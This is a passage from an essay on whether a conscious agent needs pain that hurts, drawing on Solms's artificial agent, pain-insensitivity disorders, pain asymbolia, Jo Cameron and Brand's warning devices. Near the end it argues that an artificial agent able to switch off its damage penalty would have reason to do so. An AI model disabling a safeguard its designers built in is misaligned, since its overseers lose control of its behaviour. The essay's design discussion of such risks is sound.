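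The zombie in their example has no uncertainty. A more troubling zombie would have all the uncertainty, expressed in numbers, and still feel nothing. Inspecting the mechanism can't rule that zombie out unless the theory is already known to be true. The blog post *Mark Solms' theory of consciousness* raises a similar worry, arguing that an affect without the systems that react to it is little more than an automatic program for action. On this view, an affect becomes a feeling only in a system that is already conscious, so it is "a bit circular" to make affect the foundation of consciousness. Also, the place preference test is a test for pleasure, so even a convincing pass wouldn't show whether the agent's errors feel bad.

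### What Solms plans to do if it works

Solms said in September 2025 that he would be very disappointed if the agent couldn't pass some of the main tests within three to five years. He wants researchers to agree on the tests beforehand, so that sceptics cannot make them harder after the agent has passed.

About two years before the interview, his team showed an early version of the agent to bioethicists at its institute, and their fear astonished him. He thinks this agent poses little danger to people because it is less intelligent than a zebrafish. He is more concerned that artificial agents could suffer or be exploited, and he wants experiments on them to follow rules like those for animal research. When the interviewers asked about practical uses, he said putting a conscious agent to work sounded like slavery.

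In *The Hidden Spring*, Solms says he plans to switch off any machine that turns out to be sentient, patent the method and assign the patent to a nonprofit. He would then convene a symposium of scientists, philosophers and others to recommend whether, and under what conditions, to switch the machine back on. He defends doing the research by arguing that someone else will do it if he doesn't.

The plan depends on someone recognising when the machine becomes sentient. Solms and colleagues argue that nobody can observe this directly and that no behavioural test settles it. If their theory is correct, the agent could have distressing feelings during ordinary development, long before anyone agreed to switch it off.

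### Bad feeling without suffering

One intermediate position is that a conscious agent needs negative valence but does not have to suffer. Metzinger has claimed that suffering is necessary for autonomy, because a creature that can't distance itself from a bad state has to do something about it, and so has its own reasons to act. Solms similarly wants an agent that will "give a damn" about its survival.

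In 2020, Agarwal and Edelman proposed ways to keep negative valence but avoid suffering by changing what a conscious system identifies with. For example, it might identify with the awareness in which a bad state appears instead of with the self that the state threatens.

This would be an attractive compromise for anyone who accepts Solms's account of bad feeling but doesn't want to build a miserable machine. It would work only if a machine can identify with things, engineers could change what it identifies with without altering the rest of its mind, and the machine would still act on bad states that it didn't regard as its own. Metzinger's claim about autonomy gives some reason to doubt the last of these assumptions, and nobody has tested any of them in a conscious machine.

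## What people who cannot feel pain show

Pearce's critics often bring up the few hundred people known never to have felt pain. They argue that these people injure themselves badly and often die young, and that because pain is the only thing they lack, a person must need pain to survive. *The Science of Hurt* (2005), a Harvard Magazine article for general readers, describes people who chew their tongues and lips to pieces, burn themselves and break bones without noticing, and often die in their twenties.

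The injuries are real. The claim about early death needs more care, and the claim that these people lack only pain is wrong.

### Injuries and deaths

Congenital insensitivity to pain can result from a fault in any of several genes. One of them, SCN9A, codes for NaV1.7, a sodium channel in sensory neurons. According to *A Systematic Review of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain, a Rare Disease*, neurons without a working channel do not fire in response to a painful stimulus. A fault in NTRK1 acts earlier, during development. *Silent Suffering*, a report on one affected family, explains that this gene codes for the receptor for nerve growth factor. Without the receptor, the neurons that detect pain and temperature and the nerve supply to the sweat glands fail to develop. PRDM12, a more recent discovery, regulates other genes that pain-sensing neurons need as they develop.

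All three forms lead to similar injuries. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* describes five people, of whom three had bitten off the tip of the tongue in childhood and three had broken limbs. Four of the five had the same mutation, so they may resemble each other more than other patients would. *Congenital insensitivity to pain associated with PRDM12 mutation* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports two infants with corneal ulcers and damaged tongues and lips. According to *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain With Anhidrosis*, a case report from Nepal, people with the NTRK1 form often injure themselves so badly that they lose fingers or other body parts. They also commonly have fractures, which heal slowly.

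Some of the worst damage to people who cannot feel pain builds up slowly. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* quotes a textbook description of Miss C., who once burned herself badly by kneeling on a hot radiator to look out of a window. She also didn't shift her weight when standing or turn over in her sleep, and her surgeon blamed this for the damage to her knees, hip and spine. Most people make these small corrections without thinking of themselves as being in pain.

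Deaths are harder to count because doctors have documented fewer than 300 cases of the NTRK1 form. *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* gives the best-known figure, a rough estimate that nearly 20 per cent of affected children used to die before the age of three. Survival has improved considerably with earlier diagnosis and closer monitoring.

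Many of those early deaths probably had little to do with pain. Children with the NTRK1 form can't sweat, and their fevers can quickly become fatal. According to the case report from Nepal, these fevers are usually the earliest sign of the disorder. Deaths from overheating don't show whether pain has to hurt.

Injuries do kill some people who cannot feel pain. *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl* says that accumulated wounds, burns and fractures help shorten affected children's lives. Gwern describes a Pakistani boy who walked on burning coals and stabbed himself with knives for street audiences, and who died after jumping off a roof as a stunt. His case supports the critics far better than the 20 per cent figure does.

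### What else these people lack, and what they still feel

People with the SCN9A or NTRK1 form of congenital insensitivity to pain usually lack the damage signal itself, not just its unpleasantness. They either don't notice a burn or notice it only through touch, sight or smell. Pearce's imagined descendants would still get the signal, and it would still lower their mood.

The mutations have effects besides the loss of pain. *Silent Suffering* lists intellectual disability among the main features of the NTRK1 form, and says that bones without pain fibres do not grow and heal normally. Some of the fractures may therefore come from weak bones rather than carelessness. The girl with the SCN9A mutation had a reduced sense of smell and taste, which would make it harder for her to notice smoke or burning skin.

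People who cannot feel pain still have bad feelings. Paul Brand, a surgeon who spent his career treating people with leprosy, described a girl called Tanya who could not feel pain. In Gwern's extract from Brand's book, her mother says that Tanya sometimes tore off her bandages in a fit of anger. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*, a paper on SCN9A mutations, describes a five-year-old British girl of normal intelligence who used to bite her fingers until her parents or carers reasoned her out of it. She gets upset when she sees blood. Knowing that biting does harm now helps stop her, as pain would in other people, and her dislike of blood may also help.

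People who cannot feel pain can still feel fear and distress, so they are not examples of minds without negative valence. Their injuries therefore don't refute Pearce, and those who cope well don't support him, because fear and distress may be keeping them safe.

Tanya is a harder case for Pearce because she did get some signal. Brand wrote that she felt a tingling when she burned herself or bit a finger, and rather enjoyed it, especially when it alarmed other people. By age 11, she had lost both legs and most of her fingers. But this signal made her life slightly more enjoyable when she was injured. In Pearce's proposal, injury would always make life less enjoyable, so she would have had a reason to stop.

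### Pain without distress

Pain asymbolia is a closer test because people with this condition, which follows brain damage, can feel and identify pain but don't mind it. The Viennese psychiatrist Paul Schilder described eleven cases between 1928 and 1930, according to the German review *Pain asymbolia*. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the total to date at only about 30.

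Schilder and his colleague Erwin Stengel published the first case in 1928. Their patient could tell sharp objects from blunt ones anywhere on her body, but she reacted weakly or not at all when they pricked, pinched or struck her. She never pulled her arm away forcefully or tried to avoid the person hurting her, and she also injured herself.

In 1988, Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six more patients, all of whom had had strokes. *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* summarises how the patients behaved. None of them withdrew normally from painful stimuli or responded with the usual emotion. They didn't react to threatening gestures either, and five ignored verbal threats. They seemed unconcerned about this and unable to learn to protect themselves.

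These patients are the best evidence that a person can know about damage and still not avoid it. But they had lost more than the unpleasantness of pain, so their cases don't show that this loss explains why they fail to avoid damage. A raised fist doesn't hurt, so someone who fails to flinch from it has lost some of their fear, or some of their concern for their own body. *Pain suffering and the self* notes that other writers have compared the condition to dissociation, in which people feel detached from what is happening to them.

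Researchers also disagree about which brain damage causes asymbolia. The neurologist Norman Geschwind proposed that damage to the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, disconnects the areas that sense pain from the areas that produce emotion. The six stroke patients fit this idea, but *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* points out that their lesions often spread into neighbouring areas, and that nobody has replicated the finding. Berthier's team also tested the patients soon after their strokes. The patient described in the paper had lost much of the insula on both sides, and much of the anterior cingulate and amygdala, yet pain still distressed him.

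The reverse of asymbolia may also exist. Gwern cites a 1999 report of a German man who could no longer feel heat properly on one side of his body after a stroke. When researchers applied enough heat to his arm, he became agitated and described a "clearly unpleasant" feeling. He could tell from it that something was wrong, but he could not say what kind of sensation it was or exactly where it came from.

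People with asymbolia thus lack both the distress and the motive to protect themselves. Pearce wants to remove the distress but keep the motive. Someone with asymbolia who still preferred not to be pricked, and calmly moved away, would be an example of what he has in mind, but the patients in published cases did not do this.

### Jo Cameron

Pearce prefers to point to Jo Cameron. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes her case without naming her. She had a hip replacement at 65 and rated her pain at zero throughout her recovery, except for a single score of one out of ten. At 66, she had an operation on an arthritic thumb that most people find very painful, and she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol afterwards.

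Cameron often smelled her skin burning before she noticed she had touched something hot. Scotch bonnet chillies gave her only a "pleasant glow". At 70, she scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and she said she never panicked, even in a recent car accident. She also often forgot words mid-sentence or where she had put her keys.

Habib and colleagues traced this to two genetic variants. One is a common variant of FAAH, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a natural chemical similar to the active ingredient of cannabis. The other is a deletion of about 8,000 DNA letters in a neighbouring gene, which they named FAAH-OUT. Cameron's blood contained 70 per cent more anandamide than the blood of four controls. Her son, who has the deletion but not the common variant, is only partly insensitive to pain.

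*Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues, 2023) examines how the deletion works. When the researchers cut the same stretch of DNA out of human kidney cells, FAAH's output fell by about half. They then compared Cameron's skin cells with those of four other women and found that more than a thousand genes differed at least twofold in activity. BDNF, a gene linked to mood, was ten times more active in Cameron's cells. But these were skin cells from one person, and the researchers did not show that her brain had changed in the same way. Drugs that block the FAAH enzyme have so far failed as painkillers in people, so high anandamide may not be the whole explanation.

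Some people already want to copy her mutation. In a comment thread on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one defender of the idea argues that the mutation's effects on other genes probably matter more than its effect on FAAH, and suggests targeting those genes directly if necessary.

Pearce treats Cameron as evidence that someone can be unusually happy and still live competently. She has raised two children and was fit and active at the time of the report, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that anyone without much pain will die young. But the questionnaires cover the previous two weeks, so a score of zero does not mean that her feelings have never fallen below hedonic zero. They also don't measure whether differences in how good she feels guide her behavior.

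Not feeling pain has also harmed her. Her hip had degenerated severely without hurting, and her thumb was badly deformed before the operation. Gwern adds that she broke her arm roller-skating as a child and went without treatment until it had set at an odd angle. But her wounds heal unusually fast, and in a laboratory test her skin cells closed a scratch faster than the controls' did. She may have lived so long partly because she heals well from burns rather than avoiding them.

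Cameron's case also involves selection bias, since doctors discovered her because she reached 66 and needed an operation. They would never have discovered someone with the same mutations who had died in an accident at 20. Habib and colleagues think there are probably other undiagnosed people like her, and only a study of those people could show whether her long life is typical.

### Warnings that patients could ignore

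If a signal that doesn't hurt can protect people, it should be possible to build one, and Brand tried to. He had concluded that leprosy destroys fingers and feet mainly by numbing them, so that patients injure themselves without knowing it. In an extract from his memoirs published by *Christianity Today*, he wrote that if he could choose one gift for these patients, "it would be the gift of pain".

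Brand's team spent years on gloves and socks that measured pressure and heat and warned the wearer of danger. Gwern, summarising Brand's book, says that patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. The team then added electric shocks. When patients wanted to do something dangerous, they switched the shocks off, did it, and switched them on again. Brand concluded that a warning works only if it hurts and the patient can't turn it off.

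One of Brand's patients, a man with leprosy, was so eager to get a good place in a queue that he tucked his crutches under his arm and ran on a dislocated ankle. He reached the front smiling, with the end of his leg bone through the skin, and Brand had to amputate the leg below the knee. The man could have known that running was a bad idea, but he wanted the place in the queue now, and the damage would not matter to him until later.

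A randomised trial published in 2019 by Caroline Abbott and colleagues had better results with a gentler warning. It tested pressure-sensing insoles in people with diabetes who had numb feet and had already had a foot ulcer. Of the 90 people recruited, 58 completed the trial. Everyone wore the insoles, but only one group received alerts, by sound, vibration and a visual display, when pressure on part of the foot stayed high for too long. Over 18 months, the 26 people without alerts developed ten ulcers and the 32 with alerts developed four, a 71 per cent reduction after adjusting for time in the study.

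The ten ulcers occurred in six people and the four in four people, and with numbers this small the difference could easily be due to chance. Among the 40 participants who wore the insoles regularly, the reduction was 86 per cent, which suggests that the alerts work best with regular use. But people who wear a device regularly may also look after their feet better in other ways.

The people who received alerts also changed how they walked, which is more telling. *Stepping Forward*, a review of such devices, reports that these people learned to take weight off a foot before the alert came. The difference between the groups became clear only after 16 weeks. People can therefore learn from a painless signal to make the kind of small correction that Miss C. never made, though they seem to learn slowly.

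Such a signal can also miss things that pain would catch. *The role of foot pressure measurement in the prediction and prevention* describes an earlier study in which people took pressure off the at-risk part of one foot but put significantly more on the other foot. An insole also can't detect a thorn in the hand. The US health agency HRSA still recommends that people with numb feet check them every day by sight and touch for signs of injury.

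The trial contradicts Brand's claim that a warning has to hurt, at least for motivated patients. It supports his worry about the off switch, because the insole only protects patients who wear it. Everyone in the trial could still feel fear and had good reason to dread another ulcer, so the prospect of ignoring a painless alert may have been distressing.

### Warnings that an agent cannot ignore

Brand's patients ignored warnings that didn't hurt and switched off the ones that did. He did not have a glove that could take control without hurting, for example by forcing the hand to let go of a hot pan. The designer of an artificial agent could build in a painless damage signal that interrupts whatever the agent is doing and holds its attention until it has dealt with the problem.

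In *Pain and Unintelligent Design*, the philosopher Colin McGinn imagines a perfect world in which creatures would detect danger without pain, though he grants that pain is a more effective deterrent. Pain is effective partly because it is flexible. People put up with a vaccination needle, and a climber may saw off a trapped hand to survive. An agent that always pulled away from what hurt it could do neither. The nervous system also adjusts pain to the circumstances, and the philosopher Laurenz Casser argues from this that pain's biological function is not to inform an animal about damage.

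A designer who wants the same flexibility can subtract points for damage instead of forbidding it. Suppose an agent gives an ordinary day a score of 1,000, then adds 10 for finishing an errand, subtracts 50 for injuring a hand, and adds 500 for escaping from a fire. The agent will abandon an errand that would injure its hand, because finishing would lower its score to 960. It will still injure its hand to escape from a fire, because that raises its score to 1,450. The same deduction leads to both decisions, and every score is well above zero.

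If the agent can turn the penalty off, it has a reason to do so, as Brand's patients did, because the errand is worth 1,010 without the penalty. This is true whether or not the penalty hurts. The designer has to put the off switch out of reach or make the agent care about its hand as well as the warning.

Gwern thinks a mind like ours needs pain that hurts, because it plans too badly to be trusted with a signal it can ignore. He imagines a mind that feels good whenever it carries out its plan, even while running across burning sand. If the plan is wrong, it will keep running until it dies. This is a good objection to a mind whose feelings depend on whether it carries out its plans. Pearce's proposal is different, because burning feet would lower the mind's mood whatever it had planned. Gwern allows that a machine able to plan every movement perfectly might not need pain that hurts.

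He also raises the deeper objection that a signal the mind can't ignore may simply be pain. But the urge to sneeze is very hard to resist and isn't especially unpleasant. Gary Drescher, whom Gwern quotes, explains this by saying that people plan to avoid pain but don't plan their lives around avoiding sneezes. In his view, that tendency to avoid a state is what makes it bad.

The designer wants the agent to drop the hot pan and also to plan not to pick up hot pans in future. By Drescher's standard, that planning could make the warning painful after all. Pearce could answer that people also plan to avoid things they would enjoy when something better is available.
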